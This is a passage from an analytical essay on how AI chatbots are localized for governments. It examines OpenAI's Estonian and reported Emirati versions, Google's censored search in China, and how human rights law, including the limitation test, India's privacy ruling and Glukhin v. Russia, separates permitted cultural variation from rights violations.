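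| Localization may affect language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented" | Products it provides directly to consumers |
| Each response will tell the user what type of information the law required it to omit, and why | Products it provides directly to consumers |

The promise about facts is a good one because, under it, a chatbot could explain the Thai monarchy politely, in Thai, but couldn't deny that the monarchy has critics. The promise about omissions is practical because a user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't promise to reveal the banned material, since that would defeat the law's purpose. The company also promises to identify any information it adds.

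Neither promise clearly applies to a version built for a government. If a ministry gives a chatbot to its staff or to schools, the ministry provides the service and OpenAI supplies the model. Read literally, the policy would then let the ministry change the balance of facts without telling anyone.

Two arguments support a broader reading. First, OpenAI says the Model Spec's rules apply wherever its models run and include a commitment to be transparent about changes. Second, a government chatbot that hid the opposition's case from voters might count as manipulation, which OpenAI forbids everywhere. But the policy does not define manipulation, and a ministry would call the chatbot's answers civic education. OpenAI could settle the question by extending the promises about facts and omissions to every version it helps to build.

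Even in the consumer app, OpenAI promises to notify users only of omissions made "due to legal requirements". If an official quietly asks for an omission that no law requires, OpenAI has promised to refuse, but users would get no notice if it complied.

How a company localizes its model also affects how reliably it can disclose what was left out. Software that checks answers after the model has written them can record when it removes something. OpenAI localizes partly through post-training, and a model trained to avoid a subject may not reliably report doing so. The Oversight Board found that models gave unconvincing reasons for their political refusals, so OpenAI would need a way to check the notices against what the model left out.

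### Estonia's school app

OpenAI's policy illustrates localization with a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. The project is part of AI Leap, a national programme run by a foundation that the government set up with private partners. According to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025), the plan for the first year covered 20,000 students aged about 16 to 18 and 3,000 teachers.

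The ministry of education, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI tailored the app together, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, and it has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. In November 2026 Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

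The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that, in negotiations with Estonia, OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on students' data and to store it only in data centres that both sides had approved. The ministry had also looked for a European supplier and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but its product was not ready. Officials say they would still talk to any European company whose model met their criteria, so the government can threaten to switch suppliers.

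The changes mostly adapt the app to Estonia's language and curriculum, and nothing known about it suggests political censorship. But Estonia should face the same questions as any other country. Roughly a quarter of its people speak Russian as their first language, and the state is moving all schools to teaching in Estonian. Estonian schools correctly teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government denies.

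A Russian-speaking student in Narva might ask the app about that history, or whether the change of school language is fair to her. It should give her the same facts about the history in Russian as in Estonian. Estonians themselves disagree about the language change, so it should give her the arguments for and against the government's policy. If it didn't, she could complain to a newspaper, an opposition party or a court. She might find it harder to hold OpenAI to its published promises, because schools receive ChatGPT Edu through an institution and the promise about the balance of facts is for consumer products.

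### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) that OpenAI was working with the Emirati AI company G42 on a ChatGPT adjusted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for the government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

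That last claim comes from one unnamed person and describes what the UAE hoped for, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The two companies were still working out the details, and the source didn't say what the political line would contain. It could involve something trivial, such as using the official names of ministries, or something serious, such as keeping quiet about political prisoners.

In 2018, a court sentenced the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, partly for social media posts that it said insulted the UAE's "status and prestige". An Emirati official drafting a reply to the UN might ask the chatbot who he is. If the answer describes him only as a convicted criminal, it changes the balance of facts in a way that OpenAI has ruled out for its consumer app.

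The project also serves a real need. Albergotti describes the UAE's long effort to build models that are good at Arabic and reflect the country's culture, and notes that only the United States and China can build the most advanced models. A chatbot that understands the local dialect would help people who have nothing to do with politics. But OpenAI could supply such a chatbot without making it follow a political line.

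The UAE's rulers also have a weak claim to speak for everyone the chatbot might serve. The country bans political parties, and its national council can only advise. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most residents have no vote. Citizens cannot safely contradict Emirati officials who say that a model reflects the country's values.

### What happened after February

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. When Semafor's story came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion.

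MGX has since invested more in OpenAI. In October 2026, MGX and other Emirati funds were discussing a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. On 6 November, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion of a round valuing it at $1.25 trillion. Two investors said that MGX and the Japanese company SoftBank had taken part, but did not say how much each had invested (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026)).

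Four days earlier, Altman was in Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements. According to the state news agency's account in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, three of them cover AI for the national oil company, for a state investment fund and for checking permit applications against government rules. In the fourth, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, agreed to spread advanced AI through government, business and education for five years.

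The permit system could help businesses and seems to have little to do with culture. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to a rule. So far the system consists of one pilot on food imports, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

The state news agency did not mention a ChatGPT adjusted to Emirati politics. OpenAI and G42 may have dropped the idea, built the localized version without announcing it, or made it part of the five-year agreement. That agreement includes education, so a localized version, if one exists, could reach students as well as officials.

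OpenAI had a strong reason not to offend Sheikh Tahnoon while it was negotiating with one company he chairs and raising money from another. If OpenAI did accept political changes, respect for Emirati culture would be an incomplete explanation. But the evidence doesn't show that Emirati investors obtained such changes in exchange for their money. MGX also owns shares in Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's rivals, so it is probably investing in the industry as a whole.

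### Selling sovereign AI as culture

Sovereign AI means AI systems that a state owns, controls or has adapted to its own requirements. Companies have found that appeals to culture help to sell it. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged every country to build its own AI because it "codifies your culture" and history. Nvidia would benefit if countries took this advice, because it sells the chips they would need in large numbers.

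Saudi Arabia became one of Nvidia's customers through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In August 2025 Humain launched an Arabic chatbot and promoted it as fluent in Islamic culture and values as well as the language. The product addresses a fair complaint from Arabic speakers, who number in the hundreds of millions, while most leading models come from companies that work mainly in English or Chinese.

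*In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2025) criticises American and Gulf leaders for making AI deals without serious thought for human rights, and uses Humain as an example. Humain is state-owned and decides which parts of the culture its model is trained to favour. This gives a state that has jailed people for their posts the power of selection that Uma Narayan described.

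In 2010 Hissa Hilal, a Saudi woman, came third in an Abu Dhabi television contest for traditional Gulf poetry, where she recited a poem attacking extremist clerics. Her poem is as much a part of Gulf culture as the clerics' sermons. A chatbot that preserved that culture would recite the poem for anyone who asked and explain whom she was criticising.

### When local law conflicts with rights

Under principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that can't both obey local law and respect human rights should look for ways to honour the rights anyway. According to the official commentary, it should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it did. A company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses, such as torture, as seriously as the risk of breaking the law.

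So the company first has to find out whether there is a conflict. A customer's preference is not a legal duty, even when the customer is a government. If an Emirati ministry wants a chatbot that praises the ruling families, but no law requires this, OpenAI can refuse without breaking the law.

The case would be different if the ministry cited the UAE's cybercrime law, which punishes people for mocking the state or damaging its reputation online. OpenAI could then ask for the demand in writing, read the law narrowly and block only what the law clearly covers. The chatbot might decline to write a satire of the president but still say who Ahmed Mansoor is and what the court convicted him of. It would also tell the user that Emirati law had limited the answer.

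With a government version, officials may also be able to see what people ask. A civil servant could come under suspicion just for typing Mansoor's name. Estonia's contract restricts what the companies may do with students' data. Users in the UAE would need a contract that also restricts the state, and OpenAI's general promise of privacy is too vague to do that.

When a customer or partner causes the harm, the company should, under principle 19, use its influence, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails. It must also weigh the harm that leaving would do. In February OpenAI had some influence over G42 because few companies could offer a comparable model. Its need for investment from MGX reduced that influence, as companies that take money from a government should expect.

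The commentary on principle 11 also states that a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect rights elsewhere in its business. For example, OpenAI could not answer a complaint about political censorship in the UAE by pointing to its help for Emirati students learning chemistry.

### Whether a restricted service beats none

Google made the best-known case for offering a restricted service in January 2006, when it opened a censored search site in China. It admitted that filtering results compromised its mission, but argued that offering nothing to a fifth of the world's people would compromise it more. Google told users of the site when it had removed results. In 2010, after hackers tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google stopped censoring results and sent its Chinese users to its Hong Kong site.

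In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was trying again in secret, developing a censored search app for China called Dragonfly. The reported blacklist included "human rights" and "student protest", and a prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the app would be able to answer well over 99 per cent of queries. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

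Pichai's figure supports the best argument for a restricted service. Most people search for train times, recipes and the side effects of medicines, and a mother with a sick child is better off with a good search engine than a bad one if both hide political news. The argument also applies to chatbots, because if American companies leave, people may turn to Chinese models that have their own political limits.

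But a newspaper could also be accurate more than 99 per cent of the time while misreporting only the government. The censored information matters most to people the state has harmed, who are usually few. Dragonfly would also have put them in more danger than no service at all, because it could have linked a forbidden search to the person who made it.

The argument is weaker still in the UAE, because OpenAI plans to keep offering the global ChatGPT there and to tell users when Emirati law restricts an answer. If OpenAI didn't build a version with a political line, people there could therefore still use one without it. The government may want servers inside the country or better Arabic, and OpenAI can provide both without changing what the chatbot says about politics. People who dislike the official version could run an open model on their own computers, as Albergotti points out, though a civil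 servant or a student may have to use whatever the state provides.

Critics object that a foreign company lends its credibility to the restriction. An Emirati reader knows how to discount praise of the monarchy in a state newspaper, but she may trust such praise more from ChatGPT, which people in London and Tokyo also use, especially if the chatbot has just helped her correctly with her taxes. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which AI companies extend speech restrictions beyond what national laws may require, without users being able to see it.

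A notice answers much of this objection, because readers who know that something was left out to comply with the law have less reason to take the answer as the whole truth. The defence of restricted services is therefore reasonable when the omission is narrow, disclosed and required by law. It doesn't cover an undisclosed political line that no law requires, because users could get the rest of the service without it.

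### What a company could disclose

OpenAI has promised to keep sharing what it learns about localization. Outsiders would learn most from a list of the changes in each national version and the reason for each. The company would name the law and the authority behind any legal restriction, and the customer behind any requested change. It could keep prices and security details secret, since nobody needs them to judge whether a chatbot's statements about a prisoner are true.

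Independent researchers also need access to the product. They could, for example, put 200 questions about health, religion, local history and government to the global ChatGPT and the Emirati version, in both Arabic and English. Native speakers who do not know which version produced each answer would then compare the facts. Differences in dialect or politeness would be ordinary localization. But if the Emirati version left out facts in 30 answers and gave a notice in only 5 of them, the company would have to explain the other 25.

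The researchers would need to ask each question several times and repeat the test after each update. They would also need permission to publish without the customer's approval. A government that thinks its version differs only in being better at Arabic has little reason to object to such a test.

Finally, the company should say who took part in designing the version and what financial ties it has to them. Estonia has named the ministry and university researchers involved and disclosed some of the terms on data. OpenAI could say whether anyone outside the government and G42 had input into the Emirati version, and whether it discussed the chatbot's political content with people who were also deciding on an investment.

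## How human rights law separates permitted variation from violation

Even if a company discloses every change it makes for a government, a change may still violate someone's rights. Courts and UN bodies have long dealt with governments that defend a measure by citing local culture, morals or conditions. They usually accept that countries differ, then ask how much the difference can justify.

### UNESCO's rule on cultural diversity

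The most direct rule is Article 4 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001). It calls the defence of cultural diversity "an ethical imperative", but bars anyone from using diversity to justify violating internationally guaranteed human rights or reducing their scope.

The mention of scope matters because a government can shrink a right without openly breaking it. Suppose officials read a student's private messages. Article 4 rules out the argument that her country puts discipline before privacy. It also rules out the argument that she has lost nothing because privacy there has never covered what young people write to each other.

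Like the Vienna Declaration, the UNESCO declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty. Member states adopted it at UNESCO's General Conference, so it records a position that governments agreed on, but Article 4 does not bind a state to the 1966 covenants if that state never joined them.

The rule has gained some authority since 2001. Bennoune points out that a 2005 UNESCO treaty on cultural expressions repeats it, though only to stop people from using the treaty's own provisions as an excuse for violating rights. China has joined the treaty, and the United States voted against it. In 2009 the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights included the same rule in its guidance on the right to take part in cultural life.

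### Bennoune's case against relativism

In her 2018 report, Bennoune defends the thinking behind the rule, partly by arguing that people rarely apply relativism to themselves. An official who says his compatriots have little need for privacy would probably object if a newspaper printed his own messages.

She also answers the objection about colonialism that troubled the anthropologists in 1947. Her grandfather Lakhdar Bennoune, a peasant leader, died fighting colonial rule. She regards that rule as itself a form of relativism because it gave different peoples different rights. Those who fought it wanted to be equal to their rulers, and she thinks that using their history to excuse abuses today insults them.

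She also cites people who have relied on universal rights. Black high school students carried the UN flag in the 1965 civil rights march in Selma, Alabama, and campaigners against caste discrimination in India use the language of universal rights today. In China, prosecutors used a book by the activist Qin Yongmin as evidence against him because it urged the government to protect rights in line with the Universal Declaration. A court sentenced him to 13 years in prison in 2018. These examples show that the demand for rights often comes from inside a culture, though they were chosen by an advocate and don't show how many people in each country agree.

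Some of Bennoune's recommendations go further than human rights law requires. When she presented her report to a UN committee in October 2018, she said states must separate religion and government, according to the United Nations' *Relativist Claims on Culture Do Not Absolve States from Human Rights Obligations*. Human rights law allows a country to have an official religion, as England and Denmark do, provided nobody loses rights because of it.

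Her comparison with translation is closer to the law. She wants states to consider the diversity within their own societies and recognize that a right can be carried out effectively in several ways. Suppose software stops a woman's welfare payments and she has a right to challenge the decision. Sweden might give her an online form and an ombudsman, while Mauritania might give her a hearing in her own language before a local official. In both countries, somebody independent must be able to examine the decision and restore the money. If the software reviews its own decision, then however well the government has adapted the procedure, it has changed the substance of the right.

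Governments disagree about what the substance of a right includes. For qualified rights, lawyers deal with much of that disagreement through the limitation test.

### The limitation test, step by step

Article 4 forbids governments to infringe rights, but lawfully restricting a qualified right is not an infringement. A minister can therefore accept Article 4 and still argue that local conditions justify a restriction. For example, a city's police might want to use face recognition in its markets, which affects privacy, or a ministry might want to stop chatbots from insulting the country's founders, which affects expression.

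A court first asks whether the measure interferes with a right. A system that records shoppers' faces and attaches names to them interferes with their privacy, even though they are in public. The chatbot rule interferes with users' freedom of expression, because that right covers seeking and receiving information as well as speaking.

The restriction must then rest on law. People have to be able to find the rule and foresee roughly how officials will apply it. The law on face recognition should specify whom the police may look for, for which offences, and how long they may keep the data. A ban on "insulting the founders" is likely to fail this test, because a developer could not tell whether it covers a historian's account of a founder's slaves. A restriction that an official gives the developer in a private phone call would certainly fail. The government cannot meet this requirement by appealing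 to culture, because no tradition makes an unpublished rule foreseeable.

Next, the measure needs a legitimate aim. The covenant on civil and political rights lists the permitted aims for restricting expression: protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The honour of a dead president is not on the list, so the ministry would have to argue that insults to him threaten public order. The covenant has no such list for privacy and prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, but UN experts apply much the same test. Governments usually pass this step because they can connect almost anything to public order.

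Most cases therefore depend on necessity and proportionality. A measure is necessary only if it works and a milder one would not work as well. The police might catch as many pickpockets with extra patrols, and if the ministry fears riots, it could restrict incitement and leave insults alone. Even a measure with no milder alternative can be disproportionate if it harms people too much for what it achieves.

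Local conditions matter most here. Cameras can do more good in a market where bombs have gone off than in one with only pickpockets, and a court should take that into account. But the bombings are a fact about that market, and a general claim that people in the country value safety adds little. The government also has to prove its case, so it cannot just assert that its society is different.

### Public morals and General Comment 34

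Cultural claims fit most naturally under the aim of protecting public morals. The UN's Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor the covenant on civil and political rights, was once quite willing to accept such claims. In 1982 it considered a complaint that Finland's state broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. The Committee observed that public morals differ widely and left the Finnish authorities some discretion.

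The Human Rights Committee took a stricter position in General Comment 34, its 2011 guidance on freedom of expression. Ideas of morality come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, so a state that restricts expression to protect morals must rely on principles drawn from more than one tradition. It must also respect the universality of human rights and non-discrimination. The comment is not itself binding, but it is the Committee's authoritative interpretation of a binding treaty.

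A government can easily satisfy the rule against relying on only one tradition by finding a second that agrees with the first. Several religions condemn homosexuality, for example. The non-discrimination requirement is harder to satisfy, as a Russian case shows. In 2009 Irina Fedotova displayed posters near a school in Ryazan, one of which said that homosexuality was normal, and a court fined her 1,500 roubles under a regional law protecting children's morals. In 2012 the Committee accepted that states may protect children, but it found that Russia had not explained why the law covered information about homosexuality and not about sexuality in general, and that Russia had violated her freedom of expression. Russia adopted a nationwide version of the law the following year.

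General Comment 34 also rejects laws against blasphemy, except where the speech is advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. An Indonesian company may still stop its chatbot from mocking Muhammad, because a company can choose what to write for its customers. The government would violate the covenant if it made every company do the same.

### The margin of appreciation

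The European Court of Human Rights gives states more latitude to apply a right according to local conditions, which it calls the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the authorities in England had seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. People could buy the book freely in many other European countries. The Court upheld the seizure. It found no uniform European conception of morals and thought that national authorities, who knew their own society, were better placed than international judges to say what morals required there.

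There is a good case for this approach because elected parliaments bear the consequences of the laws they pass, and judges in Strasbourg may understand little about an English school or a Turkish village. The Court also keeps the final decision and allows less room where a law affects intimate life. In 1981 the British government defended a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland by pointing to the region's more conservative morals. The judges accepted that the difference was real and many people there sincerely feared change. They still found a violation, partly because the authorities had stopped prosecuting consenting adults and nothing suggested that this had harmed public morals.

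The margin also narrows when most European states agree. In 2008 the Court considered the British practice of keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. England, Wales and Northern Ireland were the only places in the Council of Europe that let police indefinitely keep such material from anyone suspected of a recordable offence. The Court ruled against Britain and added that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

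Critics such as the Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, writing in 1999, argue that the margin of appreciation recognizes moral relativism in principle and conflicts with the universality of human rights. If judges look for agreement among governments before they protect people, they protect a right only to the extent that governments already respect it. This harms minorities most, because majorities elect the governments whose agreement the judges look for.

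France's ban on covering the face in public supports the critics. A French Muslim woman who wore a full veil challenged the ban, but the European Court upheld it in 2014, giving France a wide margin of appreciation to protect its idea of "living together". A Western government had successfully appealed to cultural difference against a religious minority. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which rejects the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression, found that the same ban violated two women's freedom of religion.

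The European Court of Human Rights can overrule a government whatever its culture accepts, so the margin of appreciation is not strictly relativism. But the Court's practice of looking for agreement among governments could be risky with AI. If most European police forces adopted live face recognition, judges might give each force more latitude just when the most people needed protection.

### Reservations to treaties

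Some states claim a cultural exception in advance by making a reservation, a statement that they do not accept part of a treaty they are joining. International law allows reservations that do not undermine the treaty's object and purpose. States have made more reservations to the UN convention on discrimination against women than to any other human rights treaty, and several accept it only where it is compatible with Islamic law. Bennoune thinks that a state cannot join a treaty against discrimination while keeping a right to discriminate, and that such reservations should have no legal effect. When the United States joined the covenant on civil and political rights, it relied on its own legal tradition to refuse any duty to ban hate speech that its constitution protects.

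### India's privacy judgment

India's Supreme Court had to decide whether a right to privacy was of any use to most Indians. In 2012, K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, a national scheme that gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Government lawyers replied that the constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. They relied on older rulings, including one by eight judges, so the Court assembled nine judges to settle the question.

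A 2010 Indian government paper, quoted by Governance Now, had already called India "not a particularly private nation", where people often share personal information without a second thought. The paper was written in preparation for a privacy law, so it described this habit without offering it as an excuse.

In 2017 the Indian government's argument was about class more than culture. Business Standard's *SC rejects AG's argument that privacy right is elitist construct* reports that the attorney general called privacy an elitist concern and argued that it should give way to the welfare benefits the state provides. At its strongest, this argument is serious because the government hoped that Aadhaar would stop middlemen from stealing subsidised food, and a hungry family may well care more about getting that food than about keeping its fingerprints private.

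In mocking the government's case, a Business Standard columnist recalled the claim that Indians will tell strangers on a train their life stories within five minutes. Even if they do, a woman who tells a fellow passenger about her divorce has chosen what to say and to whom, and has not agreed to let the state keep a record of it.

On 24 August 2017 all nine judges in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* ruled that the constitution protects privacy. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, India*, expected the ruling to lead to challenges to many Indian laws. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the judges, called the argument that privacy is an elite concern "unsustainable". He cited Amartya Sen's work on famine to show that poor people need political freedom as well as food. Justice Rohinton Nariman added that many poor Indians now had mobile phones and would want to assert their privacy against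 companies as well as the government.

There is some trade-off between privacy and a good welfare system, because a ration shop has to know something about its customers to stop fraud, although Scroll.in reported that the Court saw none. The shop can still check a card without sending a record of every purchase to a central database. Chandrachud's test allows for this because it closely follows the limitation test. The test also requires a law, which matters for AI because police forces in India have used face recognition without any legislation written for it.

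In September 2018 the Court largely upheld Aadhaar, allowing its use for welfare benefits and income tax by four votes to one. It barred the government from making people link the number to their bank accounts and phones, and private companies from demanding it. In the same month the Court relied on the privacy judgment when it decriminalized gay sex between consenting adults. In 2019 parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if their customers agreed, and a 2023 data protection law allows the central government to exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Because the Court had rejected the claim about the poor, the government had to defend Aadhaar on its merits, and much of that defence succeeded.

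### Face recognition on the Moscow underground

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) shows how judges apply the limitation test to an AI system, although Russia's government argued that the police had acted lawfully and made no appeal to culture. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, describe it as the Court's first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights.

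On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day an anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, and within two days it had his name and address. Officers arrested him at an underground station on 30 August. He said they told him face recognition cameras had identified him.

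Russians may protest alone without notifying the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros).

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record it. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, had studied similar cases and found that the police never acknowledged using the technology in their paperwork. The judges still inferred that the police had used it, because they had quickly identified a stranger from pictures that did not name him, and the government offered no other explanation and cited the decree on the underground's cameras in its defence. If the judges had insisted on records, the police could have defeated any complaint by not keeping them.

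On legality, the judges accepted that the measures had some basis in Russian law, but they had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law. Police could process faces "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court case. Russian law did not limit why the police could do this or whom they could target, and the government did not point to any system of authorization or supervision. The judges also doubted that anyone could have foreseen that a cardboard figure would count as an assembled object.

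The judges assumed, for the sake of argument and without testing it, that the police wanted to prevent crime and that the fine served to prevent disorder. OVD-Info suspected another motive, because the police did not use the technology on a similar scale against people who crossed the road illegally or travelled without a ticket. The European Convention forbids governments to restrict rights for a hidden purpose, and in 2018 the Court had found such a purpose in Russia's arrests of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In Glukhin's case, the judges could find a violation without establishing what the police really wanted.

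Russia lost because the judges found its actions unnecessary. They reasoned that face recognition is very intrusive and that its live use needs the highest level of justification. The data also needed extra protection because it revealed Glukhin's political opinions. His offence was minor and not a crime under Russian law, and he had not obstructed or threatened anyone or damaged anything. The judges concluded that using face recognition to find him met no "pressing social need" and that such searches could deter others from protesting. They also found the fine unnecessary, because the only reason the Russian courts gave for it was the need to punish a breach of the rules.

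The judges did not mention the margin of appreciation in their reasoning, and a cultural argument probably would not have saved the measure. Russia could have argued that its people value order, but Glukhin had caused no disorder. Evidence of public approval would not have helped much either. The Court quoted Council of Europe guidelines, which advise public authorities not to rely on consent for face recognition because people are in a weak position to refuse the state.

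The Court ruled only on what the police did to Glukhin and did not ban face recognition. It said that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. It also quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who went further in 2020 and urged states never to use the technology to identify peaceful protesters. Police who used it to search for an armed robber under a precise law, with a judge's permission, would have a much better case.

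### Where the law does not reach

The Court could hear Glukhin's case because the events took place before Russia left the European Convention in September 2022. It awarded him 9,800 euros in damages and 6,400 euros for legal costs, but he had little prospect of receiving the money. The Russian government had stopped replying to the Court in March 2022. Under a Russian law of June 2022, the authorities do not carry out the Court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, and Glukhin's became final in October 2023.

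Most of the world's people cannot take their government to an international human rights court. Asia has no regional court, and the United States does not accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court. The Human Rights Committee hears complaints from individuals only if their state has agreed to a separate protocol. Russia has agreed, so people there can still complain to it, but China, India, the United States and the United Kingdom have not. The Committee cannot force a government to comply. Most people's best hope is a national court willing to rule against its own government, as India's did on privacy.

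National security weakens the test even in Europe. In 2021 the European Court ruled on British intelligence agencies' practice of intercepting messages in bulk and searching them. It gave states a wide margin to decide whether they need such a system, but found Britain's unlawful because no independent body had authorized the interception and the safeguards on searches were too weak. A government can therefore keep mass surveillance if it adds enough supervision, though outsiders can rarely check how well secret supervision works.

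The Council of Europe's AI convention was meant to add duties specific to AI, but it is not yet in force. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. Four months later, the European Union was still the only signatory to have ratified it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

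Signatories have already made different choices about how to cover private companies. Norway declared to the Council of Europe that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Bennoune's comparison allows this kind of variation, as long as someone harmed by a company's chatbot can get as effective a remedy in Kyiv as in Oslo.

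## Telling real pluralism from pretext

Most appeals to cultural difference in AI governance never come before a judge. A company asked by a government for a localized chatbot has to decide for itself whether to believe the stated reason, and so does a diplomat negotiating over surveillance. Both can easily confuse whether the claimant is sincere with whether the measure is permissible.

### Sincerity and permissibility

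A claimant is sincere if the cultural value is the actual reason for the measure. A measure is permissible if it violates nobody's rights. For a qualified right, this means that the measure passes the limitation test. A claimant can be sincere or insincere whether or not the measure is permissible, so there are four combinations.

Suppose the Muslim owners of an Indonesian company stop its chatbot from mocking Muhammad because they and their customers find such mockery hurtful. They are sincere, and the measure is permissible. A rival company adopts the same rule and also cites faith, but its owners only want a contract with the ministry of religious affairs. Their appeal to faith is a pretext, but the measure is still permissible because their users lose no more than the first company's users.

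South Africa's apartheid government used cultural difference as a pretext for violating rights. From 1953 it put black children into a separate and much poorer school system, which it defended as education suited to their own communities. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible, revealed another reason in 1954, when he told the Senate that black people had no place in the white community above certain forms of labour.

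People most often overlook sincere appeals that defend violations. In the 1970s Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had officials move millions of farmers from their homes into planned villages, which he saw as a return to African traditions of living and working together. Donnelly (2013), in *Universal Human Rights in Theory and Practice*, treats this as a rare case of sincerity among rulers who appeal to tradition, but he points out that officials moved people only by force, against the strong opposition of much of the population.

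People with very different motives can make the same argument. Cao, in *Weaponizing Culture to Undermine International Women's Rights*, describes dictators who attack the Universal Declaration because it checks their power, and Western communitarians who question it because they think it imposes Western culture on everyone else. The dictators' use of the argument is not a reason to think the communitarians are wrong.

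Motives still matter in practice. Courts allow governments some latitude because officials are supposed to know their own society, and a government that hides its reason for a policy gives up some of its claim to that latitude. Knowing the reason also helps predict how officials will respond to limits. A police chief who wants face recognition to find missing children can accept a rule that restricts it to that use, while one who wants to watch strikers will look for a way round the rule.

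### Consistency and voice

Six tests help to show whether an appeal to cultural difference deserves belief:

- **Consistency:** does the claimant honour the value when it is costly?
- **Voice:** can members of the culture safely dispute the claim?
- **Independence:** did the power that needs justifying produce the agreement?
- **Fit:** does the measure track the value?
- **Timing and benefit:** what prompted the measure, and who gains?
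- **Burden:** do the people who bear the cost share the value?

The tests of consistency, fit, and timing and benefit mainly provide evidence of a claimant's sincerity. The tests of voice, independence and burden help to show whether the agreement the claimant cites is worth anything, and a sincere claimant can fail all three.

The test of consistency assumes that people who hold a value sometimes give something up for it. Sen retells a story that suggests how to apply it to a government that cites Confucian values. A governor boasted to Confucius of a man so honest that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that there is integrity in this. A government that praises family loyalty over Western individualism should therefore be reluctant to make people inform on their parents, even when that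 would help the police. China partly passes this test, because since 2012 its courts have been unable to force a defendant's parents, children or spouse to appear as witnesses.

The best evidence that a claimant holds a value consistently comes from laws, budgets and decisions in which the value worked against the claimant's own interests. Donnelly describes officials who denounce Western individualism as corrosive while they enrich themselves through corruption and plan holidays in Europe. An American administration that condemns foreign limits on speech as censorship, and then uses federal contracts to influence what chatbots say about diversity, also has a consistency problem.

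An official's hypocrisy does not show that he is wrong about his culture's values. A minister who praises family loyalty but neglects his own parents may still be right that his compatriots value it. Inconsistency can also be an ordinary compromise between values, since no government can put safety or family first in every budget.

Voice matters because the members of a society are best placed to correct a false claim about it. Dissent's *"Asian Values" and Human Rights* credits Asian democrats, activists and scholars with debunking the idea that one set of values spans the continent. They could do this only where they could publish. The evidence to look for is what happened to people who disputed the cultural claim being assessed, including whether they kept their jobs and their freedom. A general press freedom score is less useful, because a government may tolerate complaints about traffic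 but jail people for complaining about surveillance.

A company also needs to check whose views it has heard. OpenAI explains its localization policy partly by saying that governments consistently tell it they want sovereign AI they can build with the company. Governments are the customers here, and their requests do not show what a clerk in Abu Dhabi or a student in Narva wants from a chatbot.

The test of voice can mislead in both directions. The critics whom foreign journalists quote may speak good English but have few supporters at home. And people who cannot speak freely may still hold the value their government attributes to them. A claim that fails this test is therefore unproven, but not necessarily false.

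### Independence and Williams's principle

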